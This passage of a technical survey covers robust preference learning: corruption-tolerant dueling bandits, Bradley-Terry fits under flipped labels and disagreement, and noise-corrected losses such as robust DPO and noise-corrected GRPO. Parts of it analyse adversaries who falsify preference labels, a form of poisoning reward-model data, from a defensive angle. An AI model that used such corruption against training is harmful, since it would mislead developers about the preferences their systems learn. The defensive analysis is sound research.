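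The learner estimates one coefficient per feature. For each comparison it subtracts the second option's features from the first's, giving a difference vector x. It also keeps a matrix V that adds up xxᵀ over past comparisons, each multiplied by its weight. Leaving out constants, the uncertainty of a new comparison is

u = √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x),

which is large when few earlier comparisons involved a similar difference. The comparison then receives the weight

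min(1, a/u), with a = √d / C.

The learner chooses the coefficients that maximise the weighted likelihood of all verdicts so far, with a small penalty on large coefficients. For the next round, it adds each pair's estimated scores to a bonus proportional to u, similar to UCB's uncertainty bonus, and picks the pair with the highest total.

Suppose there are 25 features and the learner is designed to tolerate 100 false verdicts, so a = √25/100 = 0.05. Past comparisons add up to 400 in V for length but only 4 for humour. A new pair that differs by one unit of length has u = 1/√400 = 0.05 and gets full weight. A pair that differs by one unit of humour has u = 1/√4 = 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. A false verdict on length moves the estimate by roughly 1/400 = 0.0025. A false verdict on humour would move it by roughly 1/4 = 0.25 without the weight, but moves it by only 0.025 with it.

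No false verdict can move the estimate by more than a, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty. With a = 0.05, a hundred false verdicts can move it by at most 100 × 0.05 = 5. This equals √d, about the size of the error that ordinary noise already causes, so the learner doesn't need wider margins to allow for the adversary.

The rule weights each verdict by the pair being compared, regardless of which option the evaluator chose. Unlike dueling bandits that estimate each evaluator's accuracy, it does not identify false verdicts. It gives less weight to every verdict on an unfamiliar pair, including honest ones. This limits the harm from false verdicts, but the learner needs more comparisons.

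Di and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√T + dC and a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With d = 25 features, T = 10,000 rounds and C = 100 false verdicts, both terms equal 2,500. Both terms also grow when verdicts are lopsided, because it is hard to infer the size of the score gap from a near-certain win. The general bound accounts for this with a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry curve, 1/κ is about 10 if gaps can reach 2 log-odds and about 400 if they can reach 6. A second version of the algorithm removes this factor from the √T term, but it remains in the corruption term because the adversary can choose to flip lopsided comparisons.

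If C, the number of false verdicts, is unknown, the designer has to guess a tolerance, and the guarantee holds only if C stays below it. A tolerance of √T doesn't change the order of the regret bound for honest verdicts. A much higher tolerance would weaken that bound, because any algorithm with near-optimal regret on honest verdicts must have regret proportional to T once C reaches a large enough multiple of √T.

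A rating platform that limits each account to five votes and expects at most 20 hostile accounts could reasonably set C to 100. The assumption that the adversary sees the pair first is also realistic for human voters. But as with ratings, the bound doesn't help against a widespread slant. The slant towards length in the earlier worked example has the same effect as flipping a fifth of the verdicts. Over 10,000 comparisons, C would be 2,000 and dC would be 50,000.

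### Evaluators whose errors shrink

People sometimes learn what they like by using a system, so their errors may shrink over time. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao et al., 2025) models this by adding an error to the difference in utility between two options. The error can take any form, but its size in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), so the total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the limit falls to a tenth of its initial value by round 100 and a hundredth by round 10,000. Such an error is milder than a flipped verdict because it only shifts the probability of each verdict. In the Bradley-Terry model, a utility error of 0.1 shifts that probability by at most 0.025.

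The options form a continuous range, such as the settings of a recommendation system. One point is best, and utility falls faster the further the settings are from it. The learner compares its current settings with slightly different ones in a random direction and uses the verdict to estimate which way utility rises, rather than estimating coefficients. It then takes a small step that way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the step size is proportional to 1/(d × T^max(0.5, ρ)). Over 10,000 rounds, the steps are ten times smaller for ρ = 0.75 than for ρ = 0.5, which limits how far a wrong verdict can move the learner in the wrong direction.

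Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows as d × max(√T, T^ρ), and Cheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order, even if it knows ρ. Over 10,000 rounds, this expression equals 100d for ρ = 0.5 and 1,000d for ρ = 0.75. Their lower bound has the same order as earlier bounds for errors that have the same total but can occur at any time. So in the worst case, the decay seems to help only by keeping the total error small.

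A designer who doesn't know ρ faces a trade-off between tolerating more error and keeping regret low when feedback is honest. Steps of order 1/√T keep regret growing more slowly than T as long as the total error stays below about T^(3/4), or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Steps of order 1/T^(3/4) raise that limit to about 3,200, but on some problems they also raise regret from order 100 to order 1,000, even when every verdict is honest.

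The experiments used simulated evaluators, so they test the algorithm but not the assumption that people improve. That assumption is plausible for someone exploring an unfamiliar genre of music, or for new annotators who receive regular corrections. It fails for annotators who tire during a shift. For an evaluator with a permanent bias, ρ = 1 and the regret bound is proportional to T.

### Preferences that change without a pattern

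Saha, Koren and Mansour (*Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, 2020) let all win probabilities change arbitrarily from round to round. Requiring one option to remain the Condorcet winner throughout would rule out most of these changes, so they measure regret against the option with the highest total Borda score.

Their algorithm adapts EXP3 to comparisons. It draws options x and y independently from its current probabilities p, and if x wins it adds

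1 / (K × p(x) × p(y))

to x's running total. The second division, which ordinary EXP3 doesn't need, corrects for how rarely the learner picks that opponent, and it magnifies errors further. With ten options, if x and y each have a probability of 5%, a single false win adds 40 to the total, whereas a false rating of 1 in ordinary EXP3 would add 20. A small amount of uniform exploration keeps the probabilities from getting too close to zero.

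The regret is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which Saha and colleagues prove is the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors. With ten options and 100,000 rounds, this expression is about 4,600, compared with 1,000 for √(KT). Their proof uses a set of good options that tie with one another and beat a set of bad options 90% of the time. One good option beats the bad ones very slightly more often, which makes it the Borda winner. Comparing good options with one another doesn't reveal which one this is, so the learner must keep comparing good options with bad ones, and each such round adds about 0.2 to the regret.

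The worse rate comes from the Borda benchmark, not from changing preferences alone. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3) × T^(2/3) even when preferences never change. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm keeps its √(KT) guarantee under arbitrary change because it uses a different benchmark. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) shows that an algorithm with optimal Borda regret cannot also achieve Condorcet regret of order √T. The proof uses problems where the same option wins by both definitions, so the conflict comes from the comparisons the learner has to make.

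Film viewers whose tastes vary with the hour or the news fit this model if the changes don't depend on what the learner shows them. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) partly relaxes that condition by letting the pair on display affect the user's next situation, although the preferences in each situation still follow a sequence fixed in advance. Regret still grows as T^(2/3), but with sessions of H steps it is H^(1/3) times as large as it would be if the pair had no such effect, or twice as large for sessions of eight steps. In the hardest cases, the most informative comparisons also lead the user into worse situations for the rest of the session.

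### Longer lists and late verdicts

Many interfaces show more than two options and record one click. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (Gajane, 2024) proves that showing more options doesn't improve the T^(2/3) rate for Borda regret when preferences change arbitrarily. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) looks for algorithms that also do well when preferences are fixed, without requiring advance knowledge of which case applies.

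For Condorcet regret, the method fills the list with copies of only two options and passes the result to Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, which keeps both of its guarantees up to constant factors. The copies weaken the signal because some contests are between identical options. In a list of ten, a preference of 0.60 appears as about 0.556. The method also assumes that an item's chance of a click is proportional to its average probability of beating the other items in the list. Real users might behave differently when a page shows five copies of the same headline.

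For Borda regret, Akash and colleagues' algorithm starts with an elimination rule and tests whether the verdicts still look consistent with fixed preferences. If they don't, it switches permanently to an EXP3-style rule with regret of order T^(2/3), plus a smaller √T term. The permanent switch suits evaluators whose preferences really have begun to drift. But after a short burst of false votes, it could leave the algorithm using the slower rule long after the votes have become honest again.

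Verdicts can also arrive late, as when an annotation company returns its work in weekly batches. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, studies delays and false verdicts together in the linear model that Di and colleagues use. When verdicts are delayed, the learner has fewer of them to dilute a false one, so each false verdict has more influence. Oh's algorithm also gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, and it sets the threshold low enough to allow for both problems. Their effects on regret then add instead of multiplying, and the regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D measures the delay.

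If the delays are random, D is the average delay. If an adversary chooses them, D is the square root of their total. Over 10,000 rounds, random delays averaging 50 rounds give a D of 50, while adversarial delays with the same total give a D of about 700. The learner doesn't need the type of delay as an input, but the designer needs estimates of C and of the size of the delays to set the threshold. A company with regular batches can estimate the delays from its own records, but it can only guess C unless someone audits the verdicts.

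## What does a Bradley-Terry model learn when its assumptions fail?

A dueling bandit chooses its comparisons as it goes, but a company that trains a chatbot usually collects a large set first and then fits a Bradley-Terry model to all of them. The model assumes that every answer has one score and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Flipped labels and differing tastes both break these assumptions. The fit still produces a score for every answer, but the differences between scores no longer reliably predict which answer an evaluator will prefer or how often.

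### How one label moves the scores

The loss for one comparison is −log σ(d), where d = r(winner) − r(loser). Its slope with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so a gradient step of size α makes these changes:

r(winner) rises by α(1 − p), and r(loser) falls by α(1 − p),

where p = σ(d) is the probability that the model gave to this verdict beforehand. The step is proportional to how surprising the label was, the same weighting as in DPO.

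Training converges when the updates from opposing labels cancel out. Suppose a share P of the labels favours A, and the model gives A a probability of p. The average push towards A is P(1 − p), and the average push towards B is (1 − P)p. These are equal when p = P, so with a single pair the model reproduces the recorded frequency, whatever caused it. With many pairs, the updates have to balance for each answer overall, but not for each pair, so the number of wins the model predicts for an answer equals the number of wins in the data.

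This update is the Elo rating system used in chess. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, point out that Elo is gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, one game at a time. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, Elo's average prediction loss approaches that of the best fixed set of scores, even if the outcomes don't follow the model. They rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets they tested, including one of 1.5 million human verdicts on 129 chatbots. Yet on seven of the eight, Elo or a close relative predicted outcomes better than more flexible models that can represent cycles. The flexible models have more parameters to estimate, and most players in these datasets had played too few games to estimate them well.

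### The nearest model that fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out where the fit ends up when no set of scores matches the data. Let P be the true probability of one verdict on a pair and p the fitted one. With unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising the average over pairs of

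P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p)),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often evaluators compare it. This expression is the KL divergence between the true and the fitted probabilities. The fit therefore finds the nearest Bradley-Terry model, and rarely compared pairs have little influence on it.

In the group from the previous section, A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. If evaluators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted model ranks B first. It gives B a 63% chance against A (the truth is 49%) and a 76% chance against C (the truth is 90%). If the evaluators have the same preferences but never compare B with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly, ranks A first and ties B with C.

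Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on simulated preferences that no Bradley-Terry model fits. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model, but the average error in the win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For preferences that did follow a Bradley-Terry model, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

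The fit is exact if and only if the odds on every pair can be written as a ratio,

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = h(A) / h(B),

for some positive function h, whose logarithm is then the score. Odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A has to beat C at 9 to 1.

The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when each comparison's winner is drawn from one distribution and its loser is drawn independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. For example, an answer that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores log 3, or about 1.1. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from such a process. Some datasets clearly violate independence, such as those in which annotators write the winning answer by editing the losing one, and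 the model may be a poor choice for them.

Even when an exact fit exists, the learner needs enough of the right comparisons to find it. Connectivity measures how strongly an error in the scores would show up in the pairs that evaluators compare. If they compare long answers only with long ones and short answers only with short ones, connectivity is zero, because adding 5 to every long answer's score would leave the loss unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's squared error that doubles when connectivity halves. The learner ranks a pair correctly whenever its estimate of the difference between the two scores is off by less than the true difference, called the margin.

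They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a broad set of instructions. Training on SHP, which contains Reddit users' preferences, gave 78.4% accuracy. Training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, gave 74.0%. SHP had smaller margins than HH-RLHF but more than four times its connectivity to the test set. UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82.2%, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. Four datasets are too few to support firm conclusions, and the one with the lowest connectivity, PKU-SafeRLHF, did slightly better than HH-RLHF.

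### Random flips shrink large gaps most

A uniform flip rate ε multiplies every recorded probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, but it shrinks the log-odds unevenly. At ε = 0.2 the effect is as follows.

| True probability | True log-odds | Recorded probability | Recorded log-odds | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
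| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

No recorded probability can exceed 0.80, so no recorded gap can exceed 1.39 log-odds, however much better one answer is.

Because of this uneven shrinkage, data that fitted the model exactly before the flips no longer do. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.75 and B beats C with probability 0.75. The model then requires A to beat C with probability 0.90, and suppose it does. After the flips, the first two probabilities are 0.65, from which the model would predict 0.78 for A against C, but the recorded figure is 0.74. If evaluators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted model gives 0.64 for A against B and for B against C, and 0.75 for A against C. It ranks the three correctly, but its score gaps are about half their true size.

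Flipped labels do not change the ranking a Bradley-Terry model learns if evaluators compare every pair equally often, the model fits a separate score for each answer, and the flip rate is the same for every pair and below one half. The flips then move every answer's average win rate towards one half by the same factor, which preserves the order, and the model ranks answers by average win rate.

When some pairs are compared more than others, flips can reverse the order. Suppose X is 2.2 log-odds better than Z, and Y is 2.0 better than Z. Evaluators compare X with Z directly, but they compare Y only with M, which lies halfway between Y and Z, and then compare M with Z. At ε = 0.2, the gap between X and Z shrinks to 1.05. The two smaller gaps shrink to 0.57 each and add up to 1.14, so the model ranks Y above X. More data of this kind will make the wrong ranking more certain. Tang and colleagues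 similarly warn that Elo can misrank players when matchmaking is uneven, even if a stronger player always has at least as good a chance against every opponent as a weaker one.

Mistakes on close calls are less harmful. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who choose the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the score gap and β measures the quality of their work. These labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with every gap multiplied by β. The ranking therefore stays the same whichever pairs the annotators compare, as long as the comparisons link all the answers.

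A rule that doesn't estimate gaps also avoids uneven shrinkage. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) studies a reinforcement-learning method that uses only which option won each comparison. If every label is flipped with the same probability ε, the method's expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. The variance per label doesn't shrink with the update, so the method needs more labels.

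### Disagreement turns the fit into a vote

When evaluators differ in taste, a Bradley-Terry model fit to their verdicts ranks options by Borda score, the average probability of beating the other options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the model, such as who the evaluator is or which instructions they followed.

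The proof uses the balance between predicted and recorded wins. At the minimum of the loss, every option i satisfies

average over opponents j of σ(r_i − r_j) = average over opponents j of P(i beats j).

The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r_i, so an option with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry.

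Borda scores measure how many people prefer an option, but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose that including information about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students, makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and ten points more useful to the other 20%. On average the information adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points of usefulness. But an answer that includes it wins only 20% of the time against one that doesn't, so the model scores it 1.39 log-odds lower. The model's scores match average usefulness when disagreement acts like noise of the same kind, added independently to every option. The disagreement about Pell Grants doesn't act this way, because it is about one particular piece of content.

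The theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate, unconstrained score for each option, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies chatbot leaderboards, warns that the result may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version that allows some variation in how often pairs are compared. If both answers in every pair are independent draws from one distribution, the model ranks answers by how likely each is to beat another draw from that distribution.

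The ranking then depends on what the sampler tends to produce. In the example with A, B and C, A ranks first only if C makes up less than 2.5% of the draws. B would therefore rank first if the draws came from a chatbot that often writes versions of C. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates and proposes giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. In an experiment with language models as annotators, near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The designer still has to choose a distance measure to determine which answers count as close.

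Leaderboard designers can also decide what the ranking should measure before estimating it. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) estimate the win probability for every pair, which can be done with any machine-learning method, and correct for how often each pair was compared. From these estimates they can compute a Borda score that weights all opponents equally. The correction requires that every pair had some chance of being compared.

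Developers often collect several verdicts per pair and keep only the majority's choice to remove noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. If every pair is compared equally often, A now comes first because it beats both rivals by 51 to 49, whereas fitting the model to all the verdicts puts B first.

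A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, when scores are linear in fixed features, the fitted model can rank two answers in the wrong order even if every evaluator prefers the same one. The coefficients that would rank this pair correctly also affect many other comparisons, and those can outweigh the pair in the total loss. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

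### Learning a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s brings an answer's contests closer to coin tosses, against weak and strong opponents alike. A second version spreads probability over a fixed set of score levels. In both versions the spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't vanish as comparisons accumulate.

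The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF. Evaluators chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. The researchers then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

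| Model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by 1st percentile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
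| Score levels, ranked by 1st percentile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. In the first version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The safety gain came entirely from ranking answers by their 1st-percentile score, a cautious rule that lowers an answer's rank if some evaluators would strongly object to it. When answers were ranked by mean score, both versions put the harmful answer first more often than the standard model did.

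The experiment tested only reward models, so we don't know how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave. The cautious rule also penalises any divisive answer, so it would probably penalise including the Pell Grant information, although in that case the minority's strong preference is a reason to include it.

### A scaling test with a third of the labels reversed

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons, using clean and noisy labels. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for true preferences. A small chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers arranged these into 300,000 pairs. The clean labels always favored the answer with the higher true score. The researchers drew the noisy labels at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities,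 and 33.6% of them favored the lower-scoring answer.

The researchers then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each model to select the highest-scoring answer from up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts. They varied the number of candidates and recorded the largest average gain in true score, so the results assume the best number of candidates, which a developer without access to the true scores could only estimate.

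Their theory predicts that, when data are the bottleneck, this gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, as going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. With clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 98.9% for one with 1.7 billion. The pattern held with noisy labels but was looser, with the line explaining 95.1% and 96.3%. For the smaller model, a line in log M fitted the noisy results equally well. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more data is needed with noisy labels before the pattern becomes clear. They trained their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, only on clean labels.

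These percentages describe the shape of the curve and don't measure how much the noise reduced the gain. The noise also matched the assumptions of a Bradley-Terry model. A pair with a true gap of 4 gets the wrong label less than 2% of the time, while a pair with a gap of 0.4 gets it 40% of the time. The study doesn't test systematic bias, or the effect of reversing a third of the labels regardless of the gap, which would corrupt the clear cases too.

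### Preferences that go in circles

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry model of n options has n − 1 free parameters, while there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With ten options, the model has to fit 45 win probabilities using nine parameters. It cannot represent the cycle from the previous section, in which each of three options beats the next with probability 2/3. All three have the same Borda score, so if every pair is compared equally often, the model gives them equal scores and predicts a win probability of 1/2 for every pair.

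Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues survey, doesn't use scores. It treats two policies as players in a game, where a policy wins a round if evaluators prefer its answer. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always chooses it, which means choosing A in the earlier example where the Bradley-Terry fit picks B. A small slant that changes the Condorcet winner therefore changes the policy too.

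## Which changes to the loss reduce the effect of wrong labels?

A Bradley-Terry fit matches how often evaluators record each preference, so randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps between its scores, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Changing the loss takes far less work than relabelling a large dataset. A developer who knows the flip rate can use a loss that corrects for the flips on average, and one who doesn't can still use a loss that limits how far any single label moves the scores.

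### Three corrections for a known flip rate

As before, d is the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's score, p = σ(d) is the probability the model gives to the recorded verdict, and the standard loss is −log p.

The most direct correction puts the flips into the likelihood, so that the loss uses the probability of the recorded verdict after flips:

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

Label smoothing instead counts every label partly as a vote for the other answer:

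−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p).

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit Eric Mitchell with applying this to DPO in 2023, under the name conservative DPO. They show that smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips, and they propose a third loss, robust DPO:

[−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε).

It adapts a method for classification from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2013 paper by Natarajan and co-authors. The method combines the loss on the recorded label with the loss on the opposite label, so that the average over possible flips equals the loss on the correct label. Write L for the standard loss on the correct label and L′ for the loss on its reverse. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the new loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is reversed, and the new loss is [(1 − ε)L′ − εL] / (1 − 2ε). In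 the average, the L′ terms cancel, which leaves

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] L / (1 − 2ε) = L.

Statisticians call such a loss unbiased. Like the likelihood correction, it requires ε to be below one half.

Because log(1 − p) = log p − d, the smoothed loss equals −log p + εd, and the unbiased loss equals −log p − εd/(1 − 2ε). Smoothing therefore penalises a large gap d, while the unbiased loss rewards one. Under the standard loss, −log p, each label pushes the gap up by 1 − p. Smoothing reduces that push by ε, and the unbiased loss increases it by ε/(1 − 2ε).

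Suppose A truly beats B with probability 0.90 and ε is 0.2, so that 74% of the recorded labels favour A. With unlimited labels, the four losses give these results:

| Loss | Push from a label the model gave 0.9 | Push from a label the model gave 0.1 | Learned probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Flips in the likelihood | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.644 |
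| Unbiased | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.90 |

Smoothing makes the estimate worse because it applies the flips a second time: 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. The unbiased loss adds 1/3 to the push of every label, correct or wrong. Since 74% of the labels favour A and 26% favour B, the net extra push is towards A and is just large enough to restore the true gap.

Both successful corrections need the right flip rate. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2, the formula gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.80. If the developer assumes 0.3, it gives 1.10, which isn't a probability, and training increases the gap without limit. Overestimating the flip rate can therefore do more harm than underestimating it. A single rate may also average over large differences between evaluators, whose individual rates a learner can sometimes estimate.

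### What the corrections cost

Removing the bias doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in k features, apart from normalisation. With n comparisons, the error in the policy's parameters is at most of order

√(k/n) / (1 − 2ε),

provided that the parameters are bounded and the starting policy's answers cover all the features. The flips multiply the bound by 1.67 at ε = 0.2 and by 5 at ε = 0.4. Because the error falls with the square root of n, the learner needs 25 times as many comparisons at ε = 0.4, the same factor as in dueling bandits. By this measure, 250,000 labels with a 40% flip rate are worth about 10,000 clean ones.

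The unbiased loss also has no lower bound on a pair that evaluators have labelled only once. As the gap d grows, −log p approaches zero, but the other term keeps falling. At ε = 0.2, the loss drops by about 1/3 for each additional unit of d, so the optimiser can always reduce it by widening the gap. Repeated labels remove the problem only if they disagree often enough. With ten labels at ε = 0.2, an eight-to-two split is just enough to keep the loss bounded, but with a nine-to-one split it again falls without limit as d grows.

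The standard loss also favours an infinite gap on a pair with one label, but its push fades as p approaches 1, whereas the push of the unbiased loss never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). Most preference datasets contain a single label for each pair, so a flexible model needs regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters or early stopping. Smoothing is itself a form of regularisation. At ε = 0.2, its push is zero when p reaches 0.8, so the gap stops growing. This makes smoothing a reasonable way to limit overconfidence, even though it doesn't correct for flips.

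With the likelihood correction at ε = 0.2, the loss always lies between 0.22 and 1.61, and a label's push on the model is never more than 1/3. A label to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 has a push of only 0.03, compared with 0.99 under the standard loss. This protects a good model from wrong labels, but a model that starts out confidently wrong learns very slowly from correct labels.

### Tests on film reviews and chatbot answers

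Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a task with a known true score. A small language model, GPT-2 large, continued film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. They built 12,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, used 10,000 of them for training, and flipped each training label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the unbiased loss averaged 0.99 out of 1, the same as a model trained with DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, plain DPO averaged 0.88 and smoothing averaged 0.83.

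They also used reinforcement learning to train policies on reward models fitted with each loss. The unbiased loss again did best, at 0.94, but this time smoothing, at 0.87, beat the standard loss, at 0.78. So smoothing can help in practice even though it recovers the wrong probability from unlimited data.

The film-review task favours a loss that optimises harder, because a more positive review is always better. At ε = 0.4 the unbiased loss adds 2 to the gradient weight of every preference pair, so some of its advantage may come from harder optimisation rather than from correcting wrong labels. A second experiment used HH-RLHF, whose flip rate is unknown, so the researchers tried four values and chose 0.1. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for smoothing.

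### Rewards from fallible checkers

The same correction applies when an automated checker approves or rejects one answer at a time, as in training on mathematics problems. A checker has two error rates: it approves a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each recorded reward, which is 1 or 0, with

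(recorded reward − f) / (1 − f − m).

Averaged over the checker's errors, the corrected reward equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One checker, AceMath-7B, approved 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so the correction turns its approvals into rewards of 1.67 and its rejections into rewards of −0.03.

The training method, GRPO, has the policy write several answers to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Its subtraction cancels the shift by f, so the correction only multiplies the rewards by 1/(1 − f − m), or 1.70 for AceMath. Keeping the recorded rewards, dividing the KL weight τ by 1.70 and taking steps 1.70 times as large would have the same effect. A developer who knows the error rates can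 calculate how far noise has weakened the rewards relative to the KL penalty, but could also find the same setting by carefully tuning τ and the step size.

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the multiplication too, so correcting the rewards alone has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate how much of the group's variance comes from the checker's errors and subtract that part before taking the standard deviation.

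To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and altered half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers. The table below shows the accuracies after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first four rows use Dr. GRPO, and the last two use GRPO with both parts of the correction.

| Policy | Checker | Without correction | With correction |
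|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath-7B | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 79.1% |

The gains are consistent, but some may be due to chance. The researchers also ran GRPO with the corrected rewards and no variance adjustment, which by their algebra should match the uncorrected method. With the Llama checker, it scored 72.8%, while the uncorrected method scored 76.5%. This 3.7-point difference is larger than most of the gains in the table.

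On programming problems, the checker approved 53% of wrong answers, and the correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, trained on harder mathematics with simulated error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, reached 24.9% without the correction, 31.6% with it, and 52.2% with perfect rewards. The method assumes that the error rates stay constant, but a policy may produce more of the wrong answers that a checker tends to approve as training proceeds.

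### Influence and the breakdown point

When the flip rate is unknown or someone chooses which labels to falsify, a developer can limit the damage from each label instead. Statisticians use two measures for this. Influence is how far one more piece of feedback can move an estimate. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the feedback that someone would have to alter to move the estimate as far as they like. The breakdown point is one half for the median but practically zero for an ordinary average, because a single extreme value can move the average any distance.

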